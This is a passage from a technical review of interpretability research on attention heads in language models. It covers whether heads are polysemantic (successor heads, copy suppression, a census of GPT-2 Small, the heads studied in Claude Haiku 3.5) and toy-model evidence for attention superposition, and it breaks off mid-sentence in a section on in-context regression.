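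The full layer had 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces in regular use, compared with 226 value pieces and 97 output pieces. Describing what the layer moves therefore takes many more pieces than describing where it attends. But each piece carries only one direction, so a head that copies a wide range of information needs many pieces even if it has a single role. The counts reflect the range of information moved more than the variety of roles.

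Where a head looks and what it moves can also vary together. In the same layer, a query piece for verbs such as "is" and "seems" matched one key piece for "it" and another that responded most to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Bushnaq and colleagues found that mostly the same value pieces accompanied both matches, but at least one accompanied only the "there" piece. The information moved is therefore similar but not identical for the two matches, which fits the evidence from Jermyn and colleagues that models jointly learn where to attend and what to move.

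### When do many matches make one role?

A head can match many pairs of tokens and still have one role. An induction head can match hundreds of pairs, and removing one can leave the rest intact. It still makes sense to give them one name, because we can use the description "find what followed the current token earlier" to predict which pairs the head will match, including pairs nobody has checked. If a head instead matches "Monday" with "Tuesday" and an opening bracket with a closing one, neither pair helps us predict the other.

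The number of roles a head has still depends on how broadly each role is described. Lee and colleagues studied heads that attend to items of a requested category in a list, such as the fruits or the vehicles. Each of five categories had its own single direction for matching. One could count five roles, but the description "attend to the requested category" predicts all five and suggests what a sixth would look like. Lee and colleagues warn that their method finds the features the researcher chose to contrast, which may not be the units the model uses. In their toy model, a variable they had treated as one feature turned out to be several independent matches.

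The answer selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5 is much harder to classify. It uses different features for multiple choice, sentiment and dialogue, but the same copying. Kamath and colleagues first studied such heads on multiple-choice questions, where a query feature representing that the model was about to answer matched a "correct answer" key feature on one of the options. Weakening that key feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one changed the model's answer. When Luger and colleagues looked at one of these heads on broad data, none of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions.

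The main evidence for a single role is that the head's key weights bring features for relevant content together. Luger and colleagues found this by applying those weights to the "correct answer" feature and looking for other features that ended up nearby. Even nearly perpendicular vectors can end up in the same place. For example, (10, 0, 1) and (0, 10, 1) have a cosine similarity of about 0.01, but if the key weights keep only the third coordinate, both vectors become 1 and the head treats them as the same key.

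The score depends on the key only after the projection, so if the projection makes two key features nearly the same, any query that matches one must also match the other. A multiple-choice query would then match the content marked in a sentiment task, even if the two never occur together in the data. The query features converged in the same way. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features most strongly linked to a feature for years were all about years.

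The head may instead have many similar roles. Ordinary text can't rule this out, because it contains no case that tests whether the head would match a multiple-choice query with a sentiment key. The shared copying operation is weak evidence for a single role, since so many heads copy. That the keys converge is stronger evidence, but Luger and colleagues examined only a handful of examples and looked at the features that landed closest, so other important key features of the same head might land elsewhere. A plot of the head's main directions of variation showed one continuous cloud, but such a plot can miss distinctions in directions with less variation.

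Luger and colleagues lean towards a single role, but they have not surveyed the head systematically and don't know whether it shares that role with other heads. An intervention could test the single-role reading more directly than further examples from ordinary text. Researchers could add the key feature from the sentiment task to a token in a multiple-choice question and see whether the head attends to that token, then repeat this with other pairs of query and key features from different tasks. If the head attends to the token for most of these mixed pairs, it has a general rule for finding marked content. If it does so only for the original pairs, it has several separate rules that the label "relevant content" groups together.

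## Which heads do several unrelated things, and how common are they?

The line width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 is one of the clearest examples of a polysemantic head that researchers have found. This early-layer head computes how many characters have passed since the last newline, using output from character-counting heads in the previous layer. Luger and colleagues knew of it from earlier work on how the model breaks text into lines, then examined what it does on a broad sample of text.

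The head showed three behaviours. It attends from a newline to the previous newline, which was already known. It also attends within years. The model's tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, splits the years from 1000 to 1999 in two, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1". The third behaviour is attending within long words that the tokenizer has split, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviours covered most of the examples examined.

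Luger and colleagues found evidence that years and long words involve different behaviours inside the head, not just in the text, even though in both cases the head attends from a later piece of something to an earlier piece. As a first check, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They took the pairs of tokens for which the head's output was largest, collected the head's queries, keys and outputs at those pairs, and plotted each set along its first few directions. They coloured the points by fixed rules about the tokens, such as "a three-digit number directly after a 1", so the colours didn't depend on the PCA. The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots, so the head has different queries, keys and outputs for years and for long words.

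PCA can mislead, however. Suppose a head's keys are (5, 1) for one kind of token and (−5, 1) for another, and all its queries have the form (0, q). A plot of the keys shows two clusters far apart, but every query gives both kinds of token the same score, so the difference has no effect on attention. PCA plots can also leave out differences in directions with little variance. For these reasons, Luger and colleagues use PCA to suggest hypotheses, not to test them. Their plots include only pairs with large outputs, so they would miss a behaviour in which the head writes very little.

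Even the label "years" was slightly wrong. The features behind this behaviour were "the current token is 1" on the key side and the particular three-digit ending on the query side, which suggested that the head would treat all years from 1000 to 1999 alike. But when Luger and colleagues swapped successive years into a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They report no reason for the cutoff, and nothing in the attention patterns or the features had suggested it. It excludes only 13 years, but they are recent and probably come up often in modern text.

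### Successor heads

Researchers had described a polysemantic head in a smaller language model more than two years earlier. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, studied heads that promote the next item in an ordered sequence, so that "Monday" leads to "Tuesday" and "1" to "2". They identified these heads from the weights, by computing what a head would do to the logits if it attended only to a given token:

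$$W_U \, W_{OV} \, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

In the test for successor heads, W_E turns a token into a vector, the model's first MLP layer processes it, the head's OV circuit transforms the result, and W_U converts that into logits. A head passes for "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. Gould and colleagues call it a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens in eight sequences, which include numbers, days, months and letters. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters.

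Adding one to a number and moving on to the next month may be the same role, because Gould and colleagues found that the vectors entering the head represent position in a similar way across sequences. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found features that numbers with the same last digit share. They also trained a simple classifier to read off the last digit from the vectors for numbers. When they applied it to the other seven sequences, it gave the correct position, modulo 10, for 94 of 102 tokens. So the model represents "2", "32", "February" and "second" partly in the same way.

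They also swapped one of these last-digit features for another to see whether the head would promote the successor of the new position. When the new position came later than the old one, this worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months, but the features could not steer days or letters. So "promotes the next item" reasonably describes one role, but nobody has explained the exceptions.

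That description does not cover everything the head does on ordinary text. Gould and colleagues took the head with the highest successor score in Pythia-1.4B and ran the model on 128 random passages of 512 tokens from its training data. They replaced the head's direct contribution to the final logits with its average and noted which predictions got worse. They sorted these predictions into four behaviours:

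- In successorship, the head attends to an item in a sequence and the next token is its successor, such as "15" after "14- and".
- In acronym prediction, the next token abbreviates words in the text, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (".
- In copying, the head attends to an earlier token and the same token comes next.
- In greater-than prediction, the next token comes later in the sequence than an attended item but isn't its immediate successor, such as "third" when the head attends to "first".

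Successorship accounted for 38.2% of the head's total reduction in loss. Acronyms, copying and greater-than together accounted for about a third, and predictions that fitted none of these four behaviours accounted for the other 28.7%.

The four roles are probably not all unrelated. The head's OV weights generally favour later items in a sequence over earlier ones, so successorship and greater-than could come from one mechanism. Acronyms don't fit that explanation, and Gould and colleagues base their claim that the head is polysemantic on the contrast between acronyms and succession. These two roles can still compete on the same input, because a text that mentions "the First Limited Corporation" could continue with either "Second" or "FLC". The large "other" share may contain further roles, or cases of the four that the sorting rules missed.

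### A head with several uses in code

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites another early example, from a study of how a small four-layer, attention-only transformer completes the documentation inside Python code. One head acted as an induction head in one part of the prompt and as a loose previous-token head in another.

A follow-up experiment tested the head on ordinary training data. The researchers collected about five million rows of its attention pattern from 5,000 samples of web text and code, each row giving the attention from one position. They labelled a row only if simple behaviours accounted for at least 95% of its attention. The most common label was attention to a few preceding tokens. The next most common groups were rows in which the head attended to the tokens that mark the start or end of a text, and rows with no label. For two kinds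 of indented new line, about 87% of the rows had no label. In many of these, the head attended from the new line to an earlier, more indented one, a behaviour their classification did not include.

They then wrote code prompts for three of the behaviours. At one position in each prompt, they forced the head to attend only to the token that marks the start of the text, and checked whether the model still predicted the obvious next token.

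| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top prediction, before and after | Mean probability of the correct token, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93%, 25% | 0.28, 0.09 |
| Attending to similar indentation | 50 | 100%, 4% | 0.55, 0.11 |
| Attending to the previous token | 50 | 100%, 80% | 0.87, 0.40 |

The same change at other positions had little effect. This shows that the model's predictions depend on all three behaviours, which attention patterns alone could not show. The evidence that the behaviours are unrelated is weaker. All the prompts are code, and the researchers could not work out how the weights produce the different patterns, so two of the behaviours might be variants of one rule. The researchers suspect that training favours heads with several uses because this saves parameters.

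### A census of GPT-2 Small

We can't tell how common polysemantic heads are from individual cases, especially when researchers choose them because they look interesting. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) therefore examined every head in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads.

In this model, each head's weighted sum of values is a list of 64 numbers. Kissane and colleagues laid the lists from all 12 heads in a layer end to end and trained a sparse autoencoder on the resulting vectors of length 768. Each feature i in its dictionary is a direction d_i of the same length. They cut this direction into 12 slices, so that slice d_{i,k} is the part of the feature that comes from head k, and gave the head a score equal to its share of the total length of the slices:

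$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

For example, if a feature's slice has length 0.9 for one head, 0.3 for each of two others and zero for the rest, the main head's score is 0.9 / 1.5, or 0.6.

For each head's ten highest-scoring features, an annotator read the texts on which the feature was most active, the tokens that the heads drew on, and the output tokens that the feature promoted. If all ten features were closely related, the head became a candidate for having a single role. Only 14 of the 144 heads met this standard.

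| Judgement of the top ten features | Heads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 10% |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 6% |
| Clearly in two groups | 4 | 3% |
| Anything more mixed | 118 | 82% |

The estimate that at least 90% of heads are polysemantic includes all 130 heads below the top row. If we also treat heads with one or two exceptions as having a single role, the estimate falls to 85%.

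Some of the candidates are easy to recognise. All ten features of head 6.9 (layer 6, head 9, counting both from zero) concern induction, and head 8.1 copies prepositions such as "with" and "from". The method also recovered successor heads, previous-token heads and others that earlier studies had identified, even though the annotator mostly didn't know which heads those were. This shows that a head's top features are informative about what it does.

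Kissane and colleagues confirmed that one head is polysemantic without using the sparse autoencoder. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, for example in a sequence of captions like "Image 2/8" and "Image 5/8", and also predicts the random characters at the end of a web address. They wrote prompts for each task and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. On both tasks, ablating 10.2 increased the loss more than ablating any other head in the layer. When they tried to confirm the roles of other heads on real text, the results were messier, partly because their first descriptions were too broad. For example, "succession" should have been "succession for integers".

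### How much of the 90% comes from the method?

The judging rule is strict, since one feature that looks unrelated disqualifies a head from counting as single-role. Sparse autoencoders also learn some features that nobody can interpret. When Kissane and colleagues inspected 30 random features per layer, they could interpret 80% on average, ranging from 60% in layer 8 to 97% in several early layers. Many single-role heads may therefore have been disqualified by a few uninterpretable features.

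Random errors in the judgements are unlikely to explain most of the reported polysemanticity, because too few heads had just one or two exceptions. If each feature of a single-role head had a 20% chance of being wrongly judged unrelated, all ten features would pass with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The 14 passes would then imply about 130 single-role heads, the reverse of the reported result. But about 74 of those heads should have shown one or two exceptions, and only eight heads did. A 5% chance fits much better. A single-role head then passes 60% of the time, so the 14 passes imply about 23 such heads, of which about nine should show one or two exceptions. On these assumptions, about 84% of the heads would be polysemantic. The calculation treats the errors as independent, so a systematic error could still distort the estimate.

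The annotator read only ten features per head. The dictionaries have 24,576 features per layer, or twice that in layers 5 and 7, so an equal split would give each head at least 2,000, including some that rarely or never fire. Reading more features could disqualify more heads, but it could not reverse a failure. Kissane and colleagues therefore regard a pass as weak evidence that a head has a single role, and a failure as good evidence that it doesn't.

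However, the score doesn't account for how often a feature is active or how much it changes the model's predictions. A head could do one job nearly all the time and still fail because of a feature that fires once in a million tokens. The score also favours features that come mostly from a single head, which leaves out anything the head does jointly with others. This matters for the heads with mixed features because a head that looks uninterpretable may be polysemantic or may be part of a distributed computation, as *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* points out.

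Kissane and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound, because a single unrelated feature refutes the claim that a head has one role. This holds only if the annotator recognises when features are related. A single role can take up many features, just as it can take up many of the pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues counted. Luger and colleagues give succession and copying as examples. An annotator will easily see that "'board' is next by induction" belongs with the same feature for another word, but may miss what more abstract features have in common. The answer selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5 may have only one role, but an annotator could easily conclude that it has several. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed single-role heads for this reason, so the true share of heads with several roles could be below or above their estimate.

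Two of their own judgements show that whether a head counts as polysemantic depends heavily on how broadly its role is described. All ten top features of head 5.10 respond to the topic or setting of a text and promote words that suit it. The annotator called the head polysemantic because some of the settings are unrelated, though one could also call it a general "context" head with a single role. The annotator marked head 9.0 as possibly having one role, but a stricter annotator would have called it polysemantic, since its features concern such different things as what is happening to time, where the focus should be and what someone does to their eyes.

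The census also covers only what heads write, so it may undercount polysemantic heads by missing any that are polysemantic only in their QK circuits.

The evidence gives good reason to think that most heads in GPT-2 Small contribute to more than one kind of output, but the exact percentage is much less certain. Only head 10.2 has a published ablation check, and reading more features cannot settle how many roles a context head has.

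### Can a head have one role on all text?

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, argue by contrast that head 10.7 in the same model, GPT-2 Small, has one main role across the whole training distribution. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, the head lowers that word's probability. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and reduces its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

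Earlier studies called heads of this kind negative name movers because they lower the probability of the correct name in sentences about who handed something to whom, and anti-induction heads because, on sequences of repeated random tokens, they lower the probability of the token that induction would predict. Head 10.7 has the highest score in GPT-2 Small on both measures. Copy suppression explains both behaviours, although listing the head's roles task by task would give two. A head can therefore look polysemantic because researchers have described its behaviour too narrowly, which is the reverse of the mistake with the line width head.

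McDougall and colleagues first examined the head's weights. If the head attended only to a given token, that token's own logit would be among the ten it lowered most, for 84.7% of the vocabulary. If the model were predicting a given token, the head would attend most strongly to an earlier copy of that token, for 95.7% of the vocabulary.

They then tested how much of the head's effect would survive if it did nothing except copy suppression. At each position, they kept the head's contributions only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. From each contribution that remained, they kept only the part that lowers the attended token's own logit. They compared the resulting predictions with the original ones using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are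 identical:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{stripped}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

D_stripped is the average divergence with the stripped-down head, and D_removed is the average divergence when the head's whole direct effect on the output is replaced by its mean. By this measure, the stripped-down head kept 76.9% of the effect. Restricting only where the head's contributions come from kept 95.2%, and restricting only what it writes kept 81.1%. The description therefore misses more about what the head writes than about which tokens it draws on. For the 1% of predictions on which the head has the largest effect, copy suppression explained 88.1%.

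The test doesn't show whether the remaining 23% is a second role or part of a first role that was described too narrowly. For example, if the head also lowers the logits of words related to the one it attends to, the test would count that as unexplained. McDougall and colleagues also can't predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly, since the test uses the head's real attention weights instead of deriving them from the description.

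They also sampled examples from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, choosing cases where ablating it increased the loss. Of the sampled cases, 80% fitted copy suppression. That 5% of predictions accounts for half of the head's benefit. The other half is spread over the remaining 95%, where a second, weaker role could go unnoticed.

Their result is compatible with the census because the two groups use different standards. McDougall and colleagues ask whether one role explains most of a head's effect, whereas Kissane and colleagues ask whether any of its ten main features is unrelated to the others. If one job accounts for 77% of a head's effect and another job accounts for the rest, the head has a main role by the first standard and is polysemantic by the second. Many of the 130 heads classed as polysemantic in the census could therefore still have a main role. The successor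 head in Pythia-1.4B would not easily meet the first standard, since successorship provides only 38.2% of its benefit, though benefit is not quite the same measure as effect explained.

Head 10.7 also shows a weakness in the census. The sparse autoencoder for layer 10 learned suppression features to which 10.7 contributes the most, but Kissane and colleagues leave the head out of their table of notable heads. They suspect that their late-layer autoencoders lack some of the features that such heads write. If so, the top ten features could describe 10.7 poorly, even though researchers understand it unusually well by other means.

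### Counts in newer models

GPT-2 Small has only about 100 million parameters, and its share of polysemantic heads may not hold for current models. Role counts exist for more recent models, but they don't necessarily measure polysemanticity. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts heads in Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models into three roles on a logic task: splitting, transmission and fact retrieval. It assigns a role to 323 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with one order of the prompt, and to 377 with another. Each classified head gets only one role, so these totals can't show how many heads do several things on the same prompt.

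In Qwen3-8B, the number of splitting heads rose from 66 to 116 when the prompt was reordered, so at least 50 heads had that label with one order but not the other. Those heads may have switched from another role, or they may have had no role that the scheme recognised. Reordering the same kind of problem changed their labels, and the models do many things besides logic problems.

Counting roles from the weights would avoid this dependence on prompts. Gould and colleagues computed successor scores for heads in a range of models, and McDougall and colleagues tested where each head in GPT-2 Medium attends. The two heads that stood out in that second test were among the three that most reduced the probability of the right name in the earlier task. But each test checks for only one role, which the researchers chose in advance. The successor score identifies the head in Pythia-1.4B but doesn't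 measure whether it also predicts acronyms, because none of the test tokens should be followed by one. To count roles from the weights, researchers would also need a way to discover roles they weren't already testing for.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* states that polysemanticity appears to increase with scale, because larger models pack more functions into each head. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from size alone, since larger models presumably perform more functions but also have more heads to perform them. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has seven times as many heads as GPT-2 Small. Luger and colleagues chose the heads they examined in Claude Haiku 3.5 as case studies, so their results don't show whether polysemanticity increases with scale. They found one head with three clear behaviours and another that may have a single role. They did find the line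 width head without much searching, and they expect to find more like it. To measure a trend, researchers would have to judge all the heads, or a random sample of them, by the same rule in models of several sizes, and check that the sparse autoencoders were equally good in each.

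## Can a small trained model hold more attention behaviours than it has heads?

Nobody has a complete list of the attention behaviours in a language model, so researchers can't check whether they outnumber the heads. They can in a toy model, because they choose both the behaviours and the number of heads. Experiments since 2023 show that a trained attention layer can hold more behaviours than it has heads, but in the clearest example the layer can mix attention patterns in ways that a real head can't. In other examples, the task turned out to need fewer heads than its designers had thought.

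### Skip-trigrams with the same first token

Jermyn, Olah and Henighan described the first of these experiments in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2023), a collection of informal research notes. They trained one-layer transformers on random sequences in which some skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. These skip-trigrams were OV-incoherent, meaning that they share the attended token but need different outputs. For example, if [0] occurred earlier, the next token is [4] when the current token is [1], but [5] when the current token is [2]. A head that attends to [0] in both cases raises [4] and [5] in the same proportion each time, which is also how the error "keep ... in bay" arises.

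When the data contained more of these skip-trigrams than the model had heads, the trained model spread them across its heads, and in the published example every skip-trigram used at least two heads. The researchers drew the models as wiring diagrams, which connect each current token to the tokens it attends to and show which logits this raises or lowers. With more skip-trigrams, the diagrams soon became too complicated to read, though the researchers saw signs of a regular geometry behind them.

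They concluded that studying one head in isolation can mislead. They suggested a different unit, the attentional feature, which is a relationship between two tokens that corresponds to a combination of heads. But they didn't yet know what algorithm the models had learned, and their case for superposition assumed that each skip-trigram would otherwise need its own head.

### One head that adds and one that cancels

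That assumption was wrong. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2023), Conerly, Jermyn and Olah reported that the two heads of a simpler model can handle a large number of OV-incoherent skip-trigrams with zero loss.

One of them, which we can call the adding head, always attends from the current token to itself. It raises the logit of the token that would complete the skip-trigram, as if [0] had occurred. The other, the cancelling head, attends to [0] if the text contains one, and adds nothing when it does. If there is no [0], it attends to the current token and lowers the same logit by the same amount. With an invented effect of 10, the heads add:

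| Current token | [0] earlier? | Adding head | Cancelling head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1] | Yes | +10 to [4] | 0 | +10 to [4] |
| [1] | No | +10 to [4] | −10 to [4] | 0 |
| [2] | Yes | +10 to [5] | 0 | +10 to [5] |
| [2] | No | +10 to [5] | −10 to [5] | 0 |

In a vocabulary of 12 tokens, a logit of 10 for one token and 0 for the rest gives that token a probability above 0.999. Equal logits give every token a probability of 1/12, which is the right prediction when the next token is random.

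The cancelling head only has to rank the tokens. Suppose it gives [0] a score of 20, the current token 10 and everything else 0. In a text of about ten tokens, softmax then puts more than 99.9% of its attention on [0] if [0] is present, and on the current token if it isn't.

This is consistent with the rule that an attended token always has the same effect. The adding head takes the answer from the current token, which differs between skip-trigrams, and [0] matters only because it draws the cancelling head's attention away. So the number of heads doesn't have to grow with the number of skip-trigrams, although a narrow head may still have too few dimensions to represent all the different answers. An ordinary one-layer model might need only one head, because the direct path from the current token to the logits could replace the adding head. The toy models had trivial embeddings and unembeddings,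 which presumably ruled this out.

Conerly and his co-authors wrote that they were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description, at least in the strict sense of features as directions in activation space. The algorithm they describe has two operations, "predict as if [0] had occurred" and "cancel that unless it has", and the model has two heads to carry them out. The algorithm also has no interference, since it gives the right answer however common the skip-trigrams are.

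The trained models divided the skip-trigrams between the two heads, so that each took a subset, whereas in the algorithm one head did all the adding and the other all the cancelling. For instance, one head might add for [1] and cancel for [2], while the other did the reverse. Each head would have two roles, and each skip-trigram would need both heads. A layer like this meets the definition of attention superposition if we count skip-trigrams as the behaviours, but if we count operations, it has only two, the same as the number of heads. Although the researchers built the data out of skip-trigrams, these aren't necessarily the natural units of what the model learned.

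A common kind of ablation test would also give a misleading result on this algorithm. Ablating the cancelling head changes nothing on texts that contain [0], because the head adds nothing there, but on texts without [0] it makes the model predict [4] after every [1]. A researcher who tested only texts in which the skip-trigram occurs would therefore attribute the behaviour entirely to the adding head.

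### Ten answers from pairs of tokens

In January 2024, Anthropic pointed to further work on the question by outside researchers. Two of them had designed a kind of task they called OV-coherent, in which the current token is always the same but the right output depends on two earlier tokens together. The model has one attention-only layer. Every sequence it receives ends in [0] and contains two signal tokens, each drawn from [1] to [4] and possibly the same, among irrelevant tokens from [5] to [11]. Each of the ten possible pairs of signal tokens has its own answer.

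A head that puts all its attention on one signal token gets no direct information about the other. A model with two heads still answered every case correctly. Each head had learned an order of preference among the signal tokens and attended to whichever one in the text ranked highest. One head preferred [2], then [3], [4] and [1], and the other had the reverse order. When a text contained two different signal tokens, each head therefore attended to a different one.

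The order of preference also conveys information by elimination. If the head that prefers [2] attends to [3], there can be no [2] in the text, so the head doesn't need to raise the answer for the pair 2–3. In an idealised form, the heads raise these answers:

| Attended token | Head that prefers [2] | Head that prefers [1] |
|---|---|---|
| [1] | 1–1 | 1–1, 1–2, 1–3, 1–4 |
| [2] | 1–2, 2–2, 2–3, 2–4 | 2–2 |
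| [3] | 1–3, 3–3, 3–4 | 2–3, 3–3 |
| [4] | 1–4, 4–4 | 2–4, 3–4, 4–4 |

Suppose the signal tokens are [3] and [4]. The head that prefers [2] attends to [3] and raises 1–3, 3–3 and 3–4. The head that prefers [1] attends to [4] and raises 2–4, 3–4 and 4–4. The only pair that both heads raise is 3–4. This works for all ten pairs, though the trained weights were messier than the table.

The designers presented this as computation in superposition. Another researcher objected in a comment that a single head could do the task. It would attend equally to both signal tokens, and each token would add 2 to the score of every mixed pair that includes it and 3 to the score of the pair made of that token twice. For [3] and [4], the answer 3–4 gets 4, 3–3 and 4–4 get 3 each, and nothing else gets more than 2. For [3] twice, 3–3 gets 6 and every other answer gets at most 4. Splitting the attention between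 the two tokens halves these scores without changing their order. The head needs only four dimensions to distinguish the four signal tokens.

The commenter's broader point applies to the skip-trigram models too. A one-layer attention model is more than a collection of skip-trigrams, because tokens compete for each head's attention and a third token can change what a head does with the other two. So a task that takes ten skip-trigrams to describe may have a much simpler algorithm. When a model spreads an unfamiliar algorithm over its heads, that isn't evidence that it holds more behaviours than the heads have room for.

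In a reply, one of the designers mostly agreed, writing that they had been sloppy about the word "superposition" and had come to think that polysemantic heads, distributed behaviour and interference aren't enough to establish it. They had worked out the one-head solution on paper before training anything, but training didn't find it when the model had two heads of four or more dimensions. The heads learned opposite orders of preference instead. So a layer may spread a task over its heads even when one head could do all of it.

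The designers also trained a model in which each of the two heads had a single dimension, and it still solved the task perfectly. This result is harder to explain away, because the heads' outputs at the final token are only two numbers, which must distinguish between ten answers. The result looks more like ordinary feature superposition in a narrow space than a shortage of heads.

### Five attention features in two heads

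The January 2024 update also included a toy model in which Jermyn, Olah and Conerly fixed the true number of behaviours in advance. They defined five attention features, each with its own OV circuit and its own attention pattern, and trained a model to reproduce their combined effect with two heads. If X is the table of residual-stream vectors, A_i the pattern of feature i and V_i its OV circuit, the target is

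$$Y = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{5} A_i X V_i\right)$$

The OV circuits were random but fixed, while the vectors and patterns were randomly generated for each sample. Both the patterns and the OV circuits were highly sparse. The model received the five patterns as input and learned only a 2×5 mixing matrix M. Each row of M gave the weights for one head, whose pattern was the weighted sum of the five patterns and whose OV circuit was the weighted sum of the five OV circuits.

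We can work out the interference by multiplying out the two sums. Before the ReLU, the model's output is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{2}\left(\sum_i M_{hi}A_i\right) X \left(\sum_j M_{hj}V_j\right) = \sum_i\sum_j (m_i \cdot m_j)\, A_i X V_j$$

where m_i is column i of the mixing matrix, a vector with two numbers. When i and j are the same, the term is one that belongs in the target, and its coefficient should be 1. When they differ, the layer attends as feature i requires but moves what feature j should move, so the coefficient should be 0. Five vectors in a plane can't all be perpendicular, so some of these unwanted terms must remain if all five features have a place.

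Suppose, as an illustration, that the columns are five unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. Neighbouring vectors have a dot product of cos 72°, or 0.31, and the others cos 144°, or −0.81. When only feature 1 is active, the output before the ReLU is

$$A_1X\,(V_1 + 0.31V_2 - 0.81V_3 - 0.81V_4 + 0.31V_5)$$

As with ordinary features, this is better than dropping some features only if the ReLU removes some of the interference. If all 25 possible terms are equally large and uncorrelated, the squared error before the ReLU is proportional to the summed squares of the entries of MᵀM − I, where I is the identity matrix. Since MᵀM has rank 2 at most, this sum can't be less than 3. The model can reach 3 by representing two features perfectly and ignoring the other three. The five even vectors can also reach 3 if they shrink to a length of about 0.63, so neither option is better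 before the ReLU.

Anthropic reports that the trained model arranged its five features in a geometry that strongly resembled the one in earlier toy models of feature superposition. The sparsity of the OV circuits was important, because the researchers tended not to see signs of superposition when they made the circuits dense.

The ReLU probably explains this. Suppose feature 1 is active and each OV circuit would move a value of 1 to a different output coordinate. With the even arrangement, the five coordinates receive 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the two large negative errors to zero, which leaves the correct output and two small errors. If the OV circuits are dense, all five contributions land on every coordinate and the ReLU can only act on their total, so it can't remove an error and keep the signal.

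This is the best toy evidence for attention superposition in the strict sense. The researchers generated the five behaviours independently, so they knew there were five, and no algorithm could have reduced them to two. However, the model is only partly an attention layer, because it receives its patterns ready-made and mixes them linearly, while a real head has to compute its pattern from queries and keys using softmax.

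In the even arrangement, each head would mix the given patterns using positive weights for some and negative weights for others, but real attention weights can't be negative. Each head's mixing weights would also sum to zero, so if every row of a given pattern summed to one, every row of the mixed pattern would sum to zero. Softmax can't produce that. The result shows that overlapping is worthwhile if a layer can mix its patterns freely, but not whether a QK circuit could learn to form the mixtures. Jermyn and colleagues later used the same kind of mixing to approximate the attention layers of a real model.

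### Undoing the overlap with more heads

If a layer has overlapped its behaviours because it has too few heads, then a wider layer trained to give the same outputs might separate them again. *Gated Attention Blocks* tests this on one-layer models with OV-incoherent skip-trigrams. The replacement layer has twice as many heads as the original, and each head has an extra gate between its QK and OV circuits:

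$$G = \mathrm{clamp}\!\left(Q_G K_G^{\top},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

Q_G and K_G are gate vectors that the layer computes from the residual stream, much as it computes queries and keys. The clamp sets negative numbers to 0 and numbers above 1 to 1. The layer then multiplies each attention weight by its gate, so a head moves nothing between two positions if the gate for that pair is zero.

Training minimises the squared difference between the outputs of the new layer and the original, plus a penalty when several heads open their gates for the same pair of positions. The penalty raises each gate's value to the power 0.6, which favours opening one gate fully over opening several partly. One fully open gate contributes 1, while two half-open gates contribute 1.32 together. The researchers also fixed the size of the value and output weights, because otherwise tiny gates combined with huge outputs could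 have kept the penalty low.

In the main example, a four-head model learned five skip-trigrams. The researchers credited a head with a skip-trigram if the model still ranked the right token first no matter which other heads they removed. By this test, single heads in the original model encoded four of the skip-trigrams, and the fifth depended on all four heads. In the eight-head gated layer, each skip-trigram had its own head. The method also worked on other trained models and on models whose weights the researchers had set by hand to contain superposition.

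However, the test doesn't show that one head handles the whole rule, because it doesn't check texts without [0]. In the two-head algorithm from July 2023, the adding head would pass the test alone, because the cancelling head does nothing when the skip-trigram is present. The penalty discourages this algorithm, since both heads attend to the current token when [0] is missing, so the gated layer may well have found a simpler solution. But the researchers didn't investigate which mechanism their trained models used.

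The penalty also can't detect overlap between heads that attend to different tokens, such as those with opposite orders of preference, or between heads in different layers. It doesn't help with wide payloads either. Suppose three tasks each need two heads' worth of information from one token, in a layer with heads 1, 2 and 3. Heads 1 and 2 could share one task, heads 2 and 3 another, and heads 3 and 1 the last. Six heads could give each task its own pair, but two gates would still open each time, so the penalty would be the same and wouldn't favour separating the tasks. The researchers tried the method only on toy models.

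### Two regression tasks in three heads

The researchers behind the skip-trigram and signal-token models designed their tasks to bring out superposition. He, Pan and colleagues (2025) came across something similar in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, while studying how a single softmax attention layer learns from examples in its input. The input contains 40 examples, each with six numbers and two responses, followed by a query with six new numbers, for which the model must predict both responses. Each response is a weighted sum of four of the numbers, plus noise. One uses numbers 1 to 4 and the other uses numbers 3 to 6. The weights change from one input to the next, so the model must infer them from the examples.

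In a version of the task with only one response, two heads work as a pair. The positive head attends more to examples that resemble the query and adds their responses. The negative head attends more to examples unlike the query and subtracts theirs. Let s_ℓ measure the similarity between example ℓ and the query, L the number of examples, ω the strength of the attention and μ the size of a head's output. When ω is small, the exponentials in softmax are close to straight lines, and the pair adds

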